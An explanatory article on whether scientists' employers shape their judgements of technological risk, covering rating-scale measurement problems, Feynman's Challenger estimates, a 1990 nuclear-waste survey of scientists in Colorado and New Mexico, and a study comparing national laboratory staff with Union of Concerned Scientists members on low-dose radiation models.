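# Institutional affiliation and risk perception among scientists and engineers

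## What it means for scientists to differ about a risk

Scientists and engineers often judge the dangers of technologies their salaries depend on. Toxicologists at chemical companies assess chemicals, and engineers at nuclear laboratories assess reactors and their waste. When a scientist in an industry calls its technology safe, how much does that judgement reflect the evidence, and how much does it reflect the job? Surveys since the 1980s have found that scientists' average judgements of a technology's risk vary with the kind of organisation they work for, but the reasons are disputed. The question now also arises for employees of AI laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models.

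*Perception of risk* (1987) describes the field these surveys belong to as the study of how people characterise and evaluate hazardous activities and technologies. Risk perception is a person's judgement of how large or serious a risk is, usually given on a rating scale. A risk estimate is a narrower judgement, stated as a probability or a frequency, such as one death per million people per year. An affiliation difference is a difference in average risk judgement between people with different kinds of employer, whatever its cause.

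### How researchers measure risk perception

The cheapest way to measure perceived risk is a single question with a numbered scale. Each respondent reads the name of a hazard, such as nuclear waste storage, and rates it from 0 (no risk) to 10 (very high risk). The researcher then averages the answers within each group.

In other studies, participants compare hazards. *Rating the Risks* describes a study in which experts and three groups of laypeople (members of the League of Women Voters, students, and members of the Active Club) ranked thirty activities and technologies by risk. They gave the least risky item a 10 and scaled the rest against it, so that 12 meant 1.2 times as risky and 200 meant twenty times as risky. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. The Active Club ranked it eighth, and the experts judged it much less risky than the laypeople did.

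The groups probably did disagree to some extent about nuclear power, but they also seem to have answered different questions. The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the thirty items. The experts' ratings followed those estimates closely (a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line match), while the lay ratings followed them only moderately (0.50 to 0.62). The experts had apparently read "risk" as "deaths in a year". The ratings of the League members and students also reflected how much dread a hazard inspired and how many people it might kill in a disastrous year. Fischhoff reports in *Risk*, his guide for the US National Research Council, that when researchers asked laypeople directly for deaths in an average year, their estimates were fairly close to the experts'.

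Two scientists can just as easily disagree about what "risk" means. A rating can be thought of as the output of a private rule that combines the probability of harm, the number of people it would hurt, how dreadful it is and perhaps who bears it into a number between 0 and 10. Two scientists' ratings may differ because they assume different probabilities or because they use different rules, and the survey records only the ratings. The steps on the scale also have no fixed size. A 6 need not mean twice the risk of a 3, and someone who gives a reactor accident a 5 does not expect it to happen half the time. So if industry scientists average 4 and university scientists average 6, nobody can conclude that university scientists think harm is 50% more likely.

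Ratings on a scale are not reliable measures of probability, even when the question is only about likelihood. The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running US survey of older people, asks respondents to rate their chances of living to a particular age from 0 to 10. *Risk Ratings that Do Not Measure Probabilities* finds that the answers share several properties of probabilities but differ in key respects, and that some of the resulting patterns do not fit accurate beliefs. The same information can also affect ratings and probability judgements differently. In the experiments of *The narrative bias revisited*, stories about individual cases shifted probability judgements symmetrically up or down, but raised risk ratings rather than lowering them. This may be partly because ratings also reflect feelings. Wilson, Zwickle and Walpole (2019), in *Developing a Broadly Applicable Measure of Risk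 Perception*, found that risk perception has several dimensions but depends largely on a person's emotional reaction to the hazard.

Asking for a number removes some of the ambiguity, but Haase, Renkewitz and Betsch (2013) noted in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability* that risk research has no standard measure. They compared five formats on events whose true probabilities they knew. In *Percentage and verbal category measures of risk likelihood*, Weinstein and Diefenbach had 215 college students judge seven health problems. The students' answers tracked their risk factors no more closely on a percentage scale than on a seven-point scale with verbal labels.

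A stated probability can reveal differences that a rating scale would hide. After the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission on the accident, gathered estimates of the chance that a flight would end with the loss of the vehicle and its crew. According to his *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, they ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The high figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. On a risk scale from 0 to 10, engineers and managers might well have both chosen 1.

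However, people may not believe the risk estimates they give. NASA officials had written that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also left open whether management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability for internal use or for an outside audience. The same two questions apply to any risk estimate from an organisation with something at stake.

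### Facts, probability, acceptability and rules

Even with a perfect measure, the question "is it safe?" combines several things on which two scientists may differ. In an invented case, a factory has leaked a solvent into a town's wells, and two toxicologists, one from the manufacturer and one from a university, give their views.

- They may disagree about the facts. Rats that drank large amounts of the solvent developed kidney tumours, and the company toxicologist thinks the tumours came from a process that humans lack.
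- They may agree on the biology and disagree about the probability of harm at the trace amounts in the wells. One arrives at a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million, the other at 1 in 10,000.
- They may agree on 1 in 100,000 and disagree about whether that is acceptable. The company toxicologist points out that the older solvent caught fire; her university colleague answers that the townspeople carry the risk and get nothing for it.
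- They may agree that the risk is too high and still disagree about how strict the rules should be, with one wanting a ban and the other a filter on each well.

A newspaper could report any of these as "scientists disagree about the solvent's safety". Only the first two concern facts about the solvent. A toxicologist's training is directly relevant to those and much less relevant to the other two. Fischhoff marks this difference by using "expert opinions" only for statements of substantive expertise and "the opinions of experts" for experts' views on how to manage a risk.

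Acceptability is the hardest of the four to pin down because, as Fischhoff argues, people accept options rather than risks, and each option combines some risk with benefits and costs. Saccharin may seem unacceptable compared with using no artificial sweetener, but reasonable compared with another sweetener that costs more and seems more dangerous. Nuclear power may seem acceptable compared with other ways of generating electricity, but less so once aggressive energy conservation is also considered. Fischhoff observes that technical people in the nuclear industry seem to prefer leaving conservation out of the comparison, and suggests that they may simply favour solutions within their own expertise. If he is right, an industry engineer and an outside critic could agree on every fact and probability yet disagree about whether nuclear power is acceptable, because they compare it with different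 alternatives.

Scientists can also disagree about how a technology should be regulated without disagreeing about how dangerous it is. Some of the worry about geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate to offset warming, is more about who would regulate and oversee it than about whether it is safe. Scientific American's *Why Do White Men and Scientists Tend to Downplay the Risks* notes that both scientists and laypeople have this worry. A scientist who has it would appear cautious in a survey that asked about regulation, but might not in one that asked about physical harm.

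In practice, the four kinds of disagreement blend into one another. *Patterns of Conflict About Risky Technologies* (von Winterfeldt and Edwards, 1984) uses 162 cases to classify technology disputes and distinguishes six levels of conflict between the purely factual and the purely value-laden. Even the choice of unit for measuring risk involves values. In Fischhoff's coal mining example, today's mines are much less risky than those of thirty years earlier when measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but marginally riskier when measured by deaths per employee, because each miner now digs more coal. Both measures are correct, but a national planner has reason to prefer the first and a union leader the second.

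Questions about risk also differ in how much judgement they demand. According to Fischhoff, experts rely on judgement least when they check the competence of one study by established methods. They rely on it more when they must combine dissimilar studies or extrapolate from animals to people, and they have only judgement to rely on when no credible data exist and a decision is due anyway. *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999) makes the related claim that worldviews, ideologies and values influence scientists' views of risk, particularly at the limits of their expertise. Neither argument is evidence about employers, but if an employer does influence a scientist's judgement, one would expect the effect to be larger when the scientist extrapolates from rats to people than when the scientist counts tumours in the rats.

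### What "affiliation" covers

In surveys of scientists, affiliation most often means type of employer, such as a company, university, government agency or consultancy. Employer type is easy to ask about but leaves out a lot. A university toxicologist may fund her laboratory with a grant from a chemical company, and a survey that records only her employer will group her with colleagues who take no company money. Surveys therefore need a separate question about funding.

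A person's job within the organisation can matter too. Feynman collected estimates of the probability that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300, and the NASA management to whom they reported put it at 1 in 100,000. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. The estimates from NASA's managers and engineers differ by a factor of more than 300, while those from the Marshall engineers and the outside consultant differ by a factor of between 3 and 6. Classifying people by employer alone would have put NASA's managers and engineers in the same group. These few figures, partly from informal interviews, concern one machine and cannot establish that managers in general see less risk than engineers, but they are reason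 enough to ask about a respondent's role.

Affiliation can also mean membership of an advocacy group. People tend to join such groups because of what they already believe, so members and non-members are almost certain to differ about a risk, and the difference is weak evidence about whether membership changed anyone's mind.

Affiliation may also be related to more than how large scientists think a risk is. *Definitions of conflict and the legitimation of resources* used a survey of risk professionals to examine the hypothesis that they define what a dispute is about in ways that fit the interests of their organisations and professions. An employer can also shape a debate without changing anyone's judgement of the risk, and rating scales would not detect this influence. Fischhoff, for example, mentions scientists who leave an issue unstudied because their employer does not want troublesome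 data on it.

### What a one-time survey can show

Much of the evidence on affiliation comes from surveys in which researchers questioned each scientist once. Such a survey can show that university scientists rated a risk higher on average than company scientists did, by more than sampling chance is likely to explain. The cause remains unclear because nobody recorded what the respondents thought before they took their jobs. People who already see less risk may be more likely to take company jobs (selection), or scientists' beliefs may move toward those of their colleagues after they are hired (socialisation), and either process could produce the same averages. The survey also cannot show which group is right; company scientists might see less risk because they know the equipment better.

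A difference between employers may also be due to something else, such as the fields their scientists work in. Suppose a survey asks about the solvent in the wells, and all life scientists rate it 6 while all chemists rate it 4, wherever they work. If life scientists make up 60 per cent of the university sample and 20 per cent of the company sample, the university average is 5.2 and the company average is 4.4. The averages differ by 0.8 even though ratings within each field are the same at both employers.

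The standard remedy is to control for field by comparing university life scientists with company life scientists, and university chemists with company chemists, and then combining the results. In the solvent case, this reduces the gap to zero. Regression, the usual statistical tool, adjusts for several variables at once. In real data, a gap may remain after the adjustment. *Politics and scientific expertise* reports that in a 1990 survey of 1,011 scientists and engineers, risk perception was associated with type of employer independently of field of research.

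A difference in perceived risk between scientists at different institutions is more interesting if it remains after researchers control for other factors, but even then it doesn't show that affiliation caused it. Researchers can control only for what they measured, and broad categories can hide relevant differences ("engineer" covers people who design reactors and people who design bridges). Controlling for too much is also a mistake. If working at a nuclear company gradually raises a person's trust in nuclear managers, and that trust lowers the perceived risk, then controlling for trust removes part of the effect being studied. To establish cause, researchers need to follow the same people before and after they take a job, or run experiments that randomly assign people to sides.

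An older and better-known finding has the same problem. Experts usually rate technological risks lower than the public does, though there are exceptions. According to *The perception gap* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2012), radiation experts rate nuclear power and nuclear waste as less risky than the public does, but medical X-rays and radon as more risky. This kind of comparison can't answer the question about employers, because it compares people who have technical training with people who lack it, rather than equally trained people in different jobs. The evidence for the finding is also weaker than its reputation suggests. *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine empirical studies then available and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. It faulted the methods of the early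 studies and found that social and demographic differences between the groups could account for the results of the later ones. *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) found only one earlier test of how accurately experts and laypeople judge the size of risks, and the expert group in that test was a mixed set of 15 people.

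## The 1990 survey of scientists in Colorado and New Mexico

In July 1990, the University of New Mexico's Institute for Public Policy mailed a questionnaire about nuclear waste to 1,513 scientists and engineers in Colorado and New Mexico. Richard Barke of the Georgia Institute of Technology and Hank Jenkins-Smith of the University of New Mexico analysed the 1,011 replies in *Politics and scientific expertise* (1993) and found that perceived nuclear risk varied with type of employer, independently of field. Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues had already described the larger project in *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, a 1991 report for Sandia National Laboratories, which develops nuclear weapons for the US Department of Energy. Its totals of 570 scientists in Colorado and 441 in New Mexico add up to the same 1,011.

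### Who answered and what they rated

The researchers randomly sampled members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a general scientific society, from its physics, biology, geology, chemistry, medicine and engineering sections. They also surveyed Sierra Club members, business associations and state legislators by mail, and 1,098 households by telephone. Bassett and Jenkins-Smith (1992), in *Modeling the Effects of Uncertainty on Fear of Nuclear Waste*, explain that they chose the two states because of their long controversy over radioactive waste. Colorado had Rocky Flats, a nuclear weapons plant. New Mexico had two national laboratories and the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a storage facility for radioactive waste in the state's south-east.

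The reported response rates were 67% for scientists in Colorado and 75% in New Mexico, which are high for a mail survey. The Colorado figure appears to be wrong, since 570 replies out of 923 is 62%. The rate for both states together is 67%, so the combined figure may be in the wrong row. To check whether people who didn't reply might have felt differently, the researchers compared the risk ratings of early and late repliers. They found no sign of a difference, but they ran the test only on samples with response rates below 60%, which excluded the scientists.

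Each respondent rated the risk of four stages in the life of nuclear waste, beginning with the production of nuclear energy. The scale ran from 1 ("extreme risk") to 5 ("no risk"), so a lower number means more perceived risk. The table compares the scientists' answers with the general public's.

| Stage | Scientists' mean | Public's mean | Scientists choosing "extreme" or "a lot of" risk | Public choosing the same |
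|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production of nuclear energy | 3.00 | 2.31 | 26% | 52% |
| Temporary storage where the waste arises | 2.91 | 2.18 | 31% | 59% |
| Transport | 3.00 | 2.06 | 28% | 65% |
| Permanent storage | 3.16 | 2.26 | 25% | 56% |

The scientists saw less risk than the public at every stage, and the gap was widest for transport. But a quarter of the scientists thought permanent storage posed extreme risk or a lot of risk, while 43% thought it posed slight risk or none. Bassett and Jenkins-Smith averaged each scientist's four ratings and got a mean of 3.02 with a standard deviation of 0.82. The public's four means average 2.20, which is about 0.8 points lower, or roughly one standard deviation of the scientists' average ratings. This gap helps show how large the difference between employers is, but the comparison is rough because the public answered by telephone and the scientists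 on paper.

In a separate question, respondents rated how critical it was for government to reduce the risk from each of seven hazards, on a scale from 1 to 10. The scientists gave radioactive waste 7.66, which was lower than the public's 8.45 but higher than their own ratings for the other six hazards, including handguns (7.28) and nuclear energy generation (7.02). The average scientist apparently saw only "some risk" in nuclear waste but still considered it a leading priority for government action. This is one reason not to treat the risk ratings as views on regulation.

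Jenkins-Smith and colleagues also adjusted for some people's tendency to rate all hazards high or all hazards low. They subtracted each respondent's average score for the other six hazards from their score for radioactive waste. The result was 2.55 for scientists and 3.25 for the public, so the scientists' lower concern about waste wasn't just a habit of choosing low numbers.

### What went with type of employer

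Barke and Jenkins-Smith report that scientists in universities and in state or local government tended to see greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or for private research laboratories. This association held regardless of their field of research.

Government scientists appear on both sides of this split, so it doesn't simply divide public from private employers. One possible explanation is that the federal government had produced much of the waste in dispute, while states and counties had to live with it. That could explain why federal scientists differed from state and local ones, and perhaps also the consultants' views if federal agencies were among their clients. It doesn't explain why university scientists resembled state officials, and the survey had no question that could test it. Many federal scientists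 also have nothing to do with nuclear waste, and a wildlife biologist at a federal agency would have counted as a federal employee just as a nuclear engineer would.

The article's abstract reports that the difference was statistically significant but gives no group means, so its size is unknown here. In a sample this large, even a small difference can be significant. If, hypothetically, 500 of the scientists worked for the first set of employers and 300 for the second, a gap of about 0.12 points would be significant at the usual 5% level, given the spread of the ratings. That is a seventh of the gap between scientists and the public. A gap of half a point would matter far more, but the published result is compatible with either.

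Another problem is that none of the questionnaire's employer categories clearly fits a national laboratory. The eight options were private research, private/non-profit, federal agency, state agency, county or city agency, business/consultant, university, and other. The Department of Energy owned Sandia, but a private corporation ran it under contract, so a Sandia physicist could reasonably have ticked "federal agency", "private research" or "other". The University of California ran Los Alamos, so even "university" was a defensible answer there. The questionnaire had no category for national laboratory scientists, even though it included a question about how far respondents trusted them.

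How Barke and Jenkins-Smith classified these laboratory scientists is unknown. If the scientists saw unusually little risk and most were counted under "federal" or "private research", they could account for much of the difference between employers. If many of them ticked "university", they would have narrowed it. Either way, the article's result is about broad types of employer, not weapons laboratories, even though New Mexico had two of them. A later survey by Jenkins-Smith, Herron and Barke, reported in *Public perspectives of nuclear weapons in the post-cold war environment*, directly sampled the technical staffs of four of the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

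The scientists' views also differed by employer on much more than nuclear risk. *Politics and scientific expertise* reports significant differences in how much priority scientists gave to environmental risks and how close they thought environmental disaster was. They also differed in how willing they were to impose risks on people who had not consented, and in whether they thought society must accept some risks and sacrifices. The last two are mostly questions of value. A scientist who learned reassuring facts at work about waste containers might well rate nuclear waste as safer, but those facts would give her no obvious reason to change her mind about consent.

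The groups therefore seem to have differed in general outlook as well as in their assessment of one technology. *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards* (Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith, 2006) later cited the 1993 article as evidence that scientists, like laypeople, tend to associate technological risks with political and social values. Left-right politics is probably not the full explanation, however. In the 1991 report, scientists' political ideology had no detectable association with their ratings of nuclear waste once the researchers controlled for their other beliefs.

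### Field, sex and what they leave for employer

Views of risk also varied by field of research. Compared with physicists, chemists and engineers, life scientists tended to see the greatest risks in nuclear energy and waste, and they saw more environmental risk overall. They strongly opposed imposing risks on people without their consent and preferred stronger requirements for environmental management. Scientists with different employers disagreed on much the same matters. Scientists' views can evidently differ for reasons other than who employs them, although field and employer are hard to separate completely because degrees in engineering and ecology lead to different jobs.

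*Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists* (1997) adds a further difference. It draws on a large mail survey of AAAS members in the biological and physical sciences in the same two states, apparently the same survey. Men saw substantially less risk in nuclear technologies than women did. The study found that neither the level of scientific training nor attitudes to nature, technology and the ethics of risk explained this. The effects of sex and field were additive, which means that each contributed its own amount and the two could simply be summed. If women saw 0.3 points more risk than men, and life scientists saw 0.4 points more than physical scientists, a female biologist would on average see 0.7 points more than a male physicist. (These figures are only an illustration.)

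Barke and Jenkins-Smith controlled for field, so a surplus of biologists at universities can't fully explain the differences in perceived risk between employers. They don't mention controlling for sex in their abstract. Suppose women saw 0.4 points more risk than men, and made up 25% of the scientists at universities and in state and local government but 10% of the rest. This would produce a gap of 0.06 points between the two groups of employers, even if employers had no effect on perceived risk.

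Age could do the same. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that a scientist one standard deviation older than another rated the risk of nuclear waste 0.14 standard deviations lower on average, with the other predictors held fixed. If the consultants, federal scientists and private researchers were half a standard deviation older than the others, age would contribute roughly another 0.06 points.

Together, sex and age could therefore produce all of an employer difference that only just reached significance, but they would account for only about a quarter of a half-point difference. The abstract doesn't give the group means, so readers can't tell from it whether employer explains anything beyond sex and age.

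The 1991 report's statistical model does not show whether employers influence scientists' ratings of nuclear waste. It accounts for 54% of the variation in those ratings, but employer, field and sex are not among its predictors. Its two strongest predictors are whether a scientist thinks that halting all production of new waste is the only solution, and whether they think existing technology can make the risks acceptable. These beliefs come close to restating the rating itself. A job could also plausibly change them, so holding them fixed could hide part of an employer's influence.

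### Limits of the evidence

Scientists could describe their field in their own words on the questionnaire, but the published comparison uses broad groups such as physicists and life scientists. A physicist at a federal organisation in New Mexico is more likely to work with nuclear materials, and so to know more about how they behave, than a university physicist, who may study galaxies. In this survey, scientists who gave more of the expected answers on a three-question test about radiation saw slightly less risk from waste (a standardised coefficient of 0.09). Part of the difference between employers could therefore be a difference in expertise or in familiarity with nuclear materials.

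The sample was also limited to AAAS members. The society suits researchers with broad interests, and some engineers at nuclear companies may well belong only to specialist bodies, so the survey would have missed them. Nobody has shown that these engineers saw less risk than their colleagues in the AAAS, but if they did, the true difference between employers was larger than the one in the data.

The setting also limits how far the result generalizes. Scientists in Colorado and New Mexico had heard years of argument about nuclear waste, and many probably knew someone who worked at one of the nuclear sites. This may have made their opinions better informed, but it may also have hardened divisions that a survey in Vermont would not find. All the answers also date from the summer of 1990, four years after the Chernobyl accident. The researchers tracked opinion over time in *Changes in risk perception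 over time*, which uses three surveys in the two states, six months apart, from summer 1990 to summer 1991. But those surveys sampled random households, so they can't show whether the differences among scientists were stable or whether individual scientists changed their minds after changing jobs.

Self-selection is the hardest problem. Someone who thinks that nuclear waste poses an extreme risk is unlikely to apply for a job in its disposal, and someone who distrusts federal agencies may prefer a university. Selection and socialisation could each have produced the broad differences in outlook between the employer groups, so those differences don't show which was responsible.

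The published questionnaire asked for age but not for years in the current job or previous employers, which would have helped to distinguish selection from socialisation. If scientists new to federal organisations had already seen less risk than new university staff, selection would have been the better explanation. If the two groups had started out alike and the gap had grown with length of service, that would have been evidence of socialisation, although the gap could also have grown because dissenters left.

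Scientists may have been slow to abandon their differences, whatever first produced them. The survey asked how likely respondents would be to change their view if a neutral source reported that the risks of nuclear waste were greater, or smaller, than they had believed. Most scientists thought they would be at least somewhat likely to change in either case, but they were slightly more willing to raise their estimate of the risks than to lower it. Bassett and Jenkins-Smith found that this tendency was stronger among scientists who already saw more risk. The pattern was weak, with scientists' initial views and certainty together explaining only 3% of the variation among them, and people may not be as open-minded as they predict. Still, the pattern suggests that two groups of scientists could read the same new evidence and continue to disagree.

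### Sandia's funding

Sandia National Laboratories paid for the surveys. It had an obvious interest in the subject because it was a nuclear laboratory working for the Department of Energy, which was responsible for much of the waste in dispute. The 1991 report acknowledges "crucial help" from four Sandia staff members, one of whom, Leo Gomez, helped write the questions that tested knowledge of radiation. The Department of Energy's civilian waste office also supported Bassett and Jenkins-Smith's later analysis. The 1991 report states that its conclusions are the authors' own and do not represent Sandia's positions.

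A sponsor can influence a survey through the choice of questions. For example, one item on the knowledge test stated that the human body can repair tissue damage from radiation, and "agree" counted as the correct answer. The report's justification is that people recover from sunburn. Some scientists objected in the margins that repair depends on the dose, and 6.4% of the whole scientist sample disagreed with the statement and gave that reason. A critic of nuclear power might instead have asked about damage that the body does not repair. The association between knowledge and perceived risk did not change when the researchers reran their analysis with those answers marked as correct.

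It is much harder to see how Sandia's funding could have created the difference between employers. University scientists and consultants answered the same questions on the same scale, so a slanted question would probably have moved both groups' answers in the same direction. The funding could have distorted the comparison if, for example, university scientists had reacted against a questionnaire they associated with a weapons laboratory. But the result did little to help the sponsor, since opponents of a waste site could cite it as a reason to discount reassurance from federal and private scientists. The funding is a good reason to examine the survey's wording and the interpretation of its results, but it is not evidence that the ratings are wrong.

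A simple employer category can miss who funds a scientist's work. If Jenkins-Smith had filled in his own questionnaire, he would presumably have ticked "university", and nothing on the form would have recorded that a nuclear laboratory had paid for his research.

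## Nuclear laboratory scientists and members of the Union of Concerned Scientists

The 1990 questionnaire had no category for scientists at the national laboratories. In 1993 and 1994, the same research group sent one questionnaire to technical staff at four Department of Energy laboratories and to members of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), an advocacy organisation that has taken part in nuclear policy debates since 1969. In two of the questions, the researchers asked respondents which of three models of cancer risk from low doses of radiation was most likely to be correct, and which one safety standards should assume.

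Barke and colleagues analysed the answers in a 2006 working paper, and Silva, Jenkins-Smith and Barke published the journal version in 2007 as *Reconciling Scientists' Beliefs about Radiation Risks and Social Norms*. The study is useful because it used a pair of questions. A single rating of risk would not distinguish scientists who want strict radiation limits because they think low doses are dangerous from those who think low doses are probably harmless but still want a margin for error.

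### Three models of low-dose risk

Scientists broadly agree about larger doses. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The scientific jigsaw puzzle* (2012), almost everyone accepts that radiation causes extra cancers above 0.1 sievert (Sv), the dose an average American gets from natural background radiation in 40 years. The argument is about what happens below that. A dose-response model is a rule relating the amount of exposure to the probability of harm. If D is the dose in sieverts and R is the added lifetime probability of cancer, the three models in the survey look roughly like this:

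- **Linear no-threshold (LNT):** R = aD. Halving the dose halves the risk, all the way down to zero.
- **Threshold:** R = 0 up to some dose T, and R = b(D − T) above it. Doses below T do no harm.
- **Supralinear:** R = c√D. Risk still falls as the dose falls, but more slowly than the dose does, so each unit of radiation does the most harm at low doses.

With the invented values a = 0.05, T = 0.1, b = 0.0556 and c = 0.05, all three models give an added risk of 5% at a dose of 1 Sv, but they differ widely at a low dose. At 0.01 Sv, or about four years of background radiation, the LNT model gives 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. The threshold model gives zero, because 0.01 is below 0.1. The supralinear model gives 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. If 10,000 people each received this dose, the models would predict 5, 0 and 50 extra cancers.

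It is very hard to tell from health records which prediction is right. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 people would develop cancer at some point anyway. Chance alone would typically move that total by about 50 in either direction, so even the supralinear model's 50 extra cases would be hard to detect, and the LNT model's 5 would be undetectable.

The choice of model matters a great deal for policy. Regulators have long relied mainly on the LNT model, which many supporters of nuclear programmes say overestimates the risk and critics say underestimates it. Barke and colleagues cite a government estimate that the planned waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada would cost $35 billion if the permitted dose were 0.001 Sv a year, and over $1 trillion if it were less than 0.0001 Sv a year.

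The survey's wording makes the threshold option somewhat ambiguous. In the questionnaire, reproduced in the 1994 report by Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, this option is a "quadratic relationship" with "minimal" effects below some threshold. But a quadratic curve, R = kD², has no threshold. With k = 0.05, it still gives a risk of 1 in 200,000 at 0.01 Sv. Some scientists who chose this option may therefore have thought that low doses do a little harm, but less than the LNT model implies.

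### Who answered

The UCS sample came from the 80,000 members of the organisation's Action Network. Barke and colleagues wrote to 2,148 of them and received 1,155 usable replies, a response rate of 55%. The laboratory sample produced 1,226 replies, a response rate of 53%. The researchers kept only people with a master's degree or doctorate, which left 865 UCS members and 872 laboratory scientists.

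Response rates were 83% at Lawrence Berkeley, 70% at Sandia, 58% at Pacific Northwest and 30% at Los Alamos. Five other national laboratories, including Lawrence Livermore and Oak Ridge, declined to take part. Sandia, which again paid for the research, supplied about half of the laboratory replies. Another quarter came from Lawrence Berkeley and Pacific Northwest, which don't normally do nuclear weapons research. Because the sampling was so uneven, Barke and colleagues don't treat their percentages as estimates for laboratory staff as a whole.

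The groups also differed in training and age. Engineers made up 47% of the laboratory scientists and 11% of the UCS members, while life scientists made up 4% and 29%. Physical scientists and engineers together made up 86% of the laboratory scientists and about half of the UCS members. Many respondents were therefore judging a biological question outside their own field. The average laboratory scientist was 44 and the average UCS member was 54.

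According to the 1994 report, the UCS members replied between August and December 1993, and the laboratory staff between October 1993 and March 1994. The working paper doesn't give these dates. Its results describe opinion more than a decade before its publication.

### What they believed and what they recommended

The table gives each group's answers to the two questions.

| Model | Laboratories: most likely correct | Laboratories: for safety standards | UCS: most likely correct | UCS: for safety standards |
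|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 70.2% | 27.5% | 47.7% | 15.8% |
| Linear no-threshold | 12.0% | 43.2% | 21.1% | 36.2% |
| Supralinear | 2.6% | 17.2% | 9.8% | 35.7% |
| Don't know | 15.2% | 12.1% | 21.4% | 12.3% |

The groups disagreed about the facts. Among those who gave an opinion, 83% of laboratory scientists and 61% of UCS members thought the threshold model most likely. Most UCS members with an opinion therefore thought low doses less harmful than the regulators' usual model implies, even though they had joined an organisation known for its warnings about nuclear technology.

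Few in either group wanted to write the threshold model into safety rules. Laboratory scientists mostly moved to the LNT model, and UCS members split almost evenly between the LNT and supralinear models. Barke and colleagues define a precautionary shift as recommending a model that implies more risk than the one a person believes. Excluding "don't know" answers, 53.1% of laboratory scientists and 50.2% of UCS members made such a shift. Fewer than 1% of either group shifted in the opposite direction.

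This comparison slightly understates the UCS members' caution, because anyone who already believes the supralinear model can't choose a stricter one. About 12% of UCS members with an opinion believed it, compared with 3% of laboratory scientists. Without them, the figures are very roughly 57% for the UCS and 55% for the laboratories, which are still close.

Another way to check this is to score the threshold model 0, the LNT model 1 and the supralinear model 2, ignoring the "don't know" answers. The laboratory scientists' average goes from 0.20 for belief to 0.88 for standards, and the UCS average from 0.52 to 1.23. Both averages rise by about 0.7, so the gap between them barely changes (0.32 for belief, 0.34 for standards). The scoring is crude because it assumes that the two steps between models are the same size, but it suggests that the groups recommended different standards mainly because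 they believed different things about radiation, and hardly at all because one was more cautious.

People who didn't know which model was correct also tended to be cautious. They made up 18% of the combined sample. More than half of them still recommended a model for safety standards, and almost all of those chose the LNT or supralinear model.

Answers to the second question show that laboratory scientists were about as willing as UCS members to add a safety margin, but started from a lower estimate of the risk. If the researchers had asked only about standards, the UCS members would have looked more cautious than the laboratory scientists. The 1990 survey could not separate caution from risk estimates in this way for nuclear waste.

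However, people may adjust their factual beliefs to fit the policy they want. A respondent who dislikes nuclear power could report believing in the LNT model partly for that reason. The two questions separate respondents' stated factual beliefs from their policy recommendations, but they can't show where those beliefs came from.

### Which values went with the extra caution

Barke and colleagues next asked why some scientists made a precautionary shift and others with the same factual belief did not. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of an outcome when the others stay fixed. The table gives the main results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1.35 means each extra point on a seven-point scale goes with 35% higher odds of making the shift, and a ratio below 1 means lower odds. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

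| Characteristic | Threshold to LNT | Threshold to supralinear | LNT to supralinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian views | 0.96 | 1.35* | 1.38* |
| Willingness to impose risks on people for society's benefit | 0.96 | 0.73* | 0.90 |
| Preference for leaving technical decisions to experts | 0.73* | 0.78* | 1.03 |
| Priority for the economy over the environment | 0.91 | 0.78* | 1.17 |
| Confidence in science as a way of knowing | 1.16* | 1.18 | 0.69* |
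| Belief that science changes through revolutions | 1.07 | 1.27* | 1.31* |
| Group (laboratory or UCS) | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.97 |

The researchers measured egalitarian views with three statements, including one that society needs a "fairness revolution". Egalitarians were more likely to recommend the supralinear model, whether they believed in a threshold or in the LNT model. Egalitarian views had no detectable effect on the smaller step from believing in a threshold to recommending the LNT model. Confidence in science seems to have made scientists favor the LNT model. Those with more confidence were more likely to recommend it if they believed in a threshold, and less likely to recommend the supralinear model instead if they believed in the LNT model.

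Two of these results concern beliefs about science. Someone who expects current scientific knowledge to be overturned has a reason to want a wider safety margin. Political ideology had no detectable association with any of the shifts once the researchers controlled for the other values.

UCS members scored 1.5 points higher than laboratory scientists on the egalitarian scale. At an odds ratio of 1.35 per point, that difference corresponds to about 55% higher odds of jumping from the threshold model to the supralinear one. But UCS members were also about ten years older on average, and older scientists were less likely to make this jump, with the age difference corresponding to nearly 30% lower odds. These differences can partly cancel out, which may be one reason the two groups' overall rates of precaution were so similar.

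Group membership itself had no detectable association with any of the shifts. For the shift from threshold to supralinear, the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.9 for the odds ratio, so a moderate difference in either direction is still possible. The analysis also controls for values, so it would miss any effect that a laboratory had by changing its scientists' values.

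The regressions compare people who believe the same model, so they also cannot explain the largest difference between the groups, which is that 70% of laboratory scientists but only 48% of UCS members believed in a threshold. Field could account for part of that gap. If, hypothetically, life scientists were 20 percentage points less likely than others to choose the threshold model, the UCS's larger share of life scientists would produce 5 of the 22 points.

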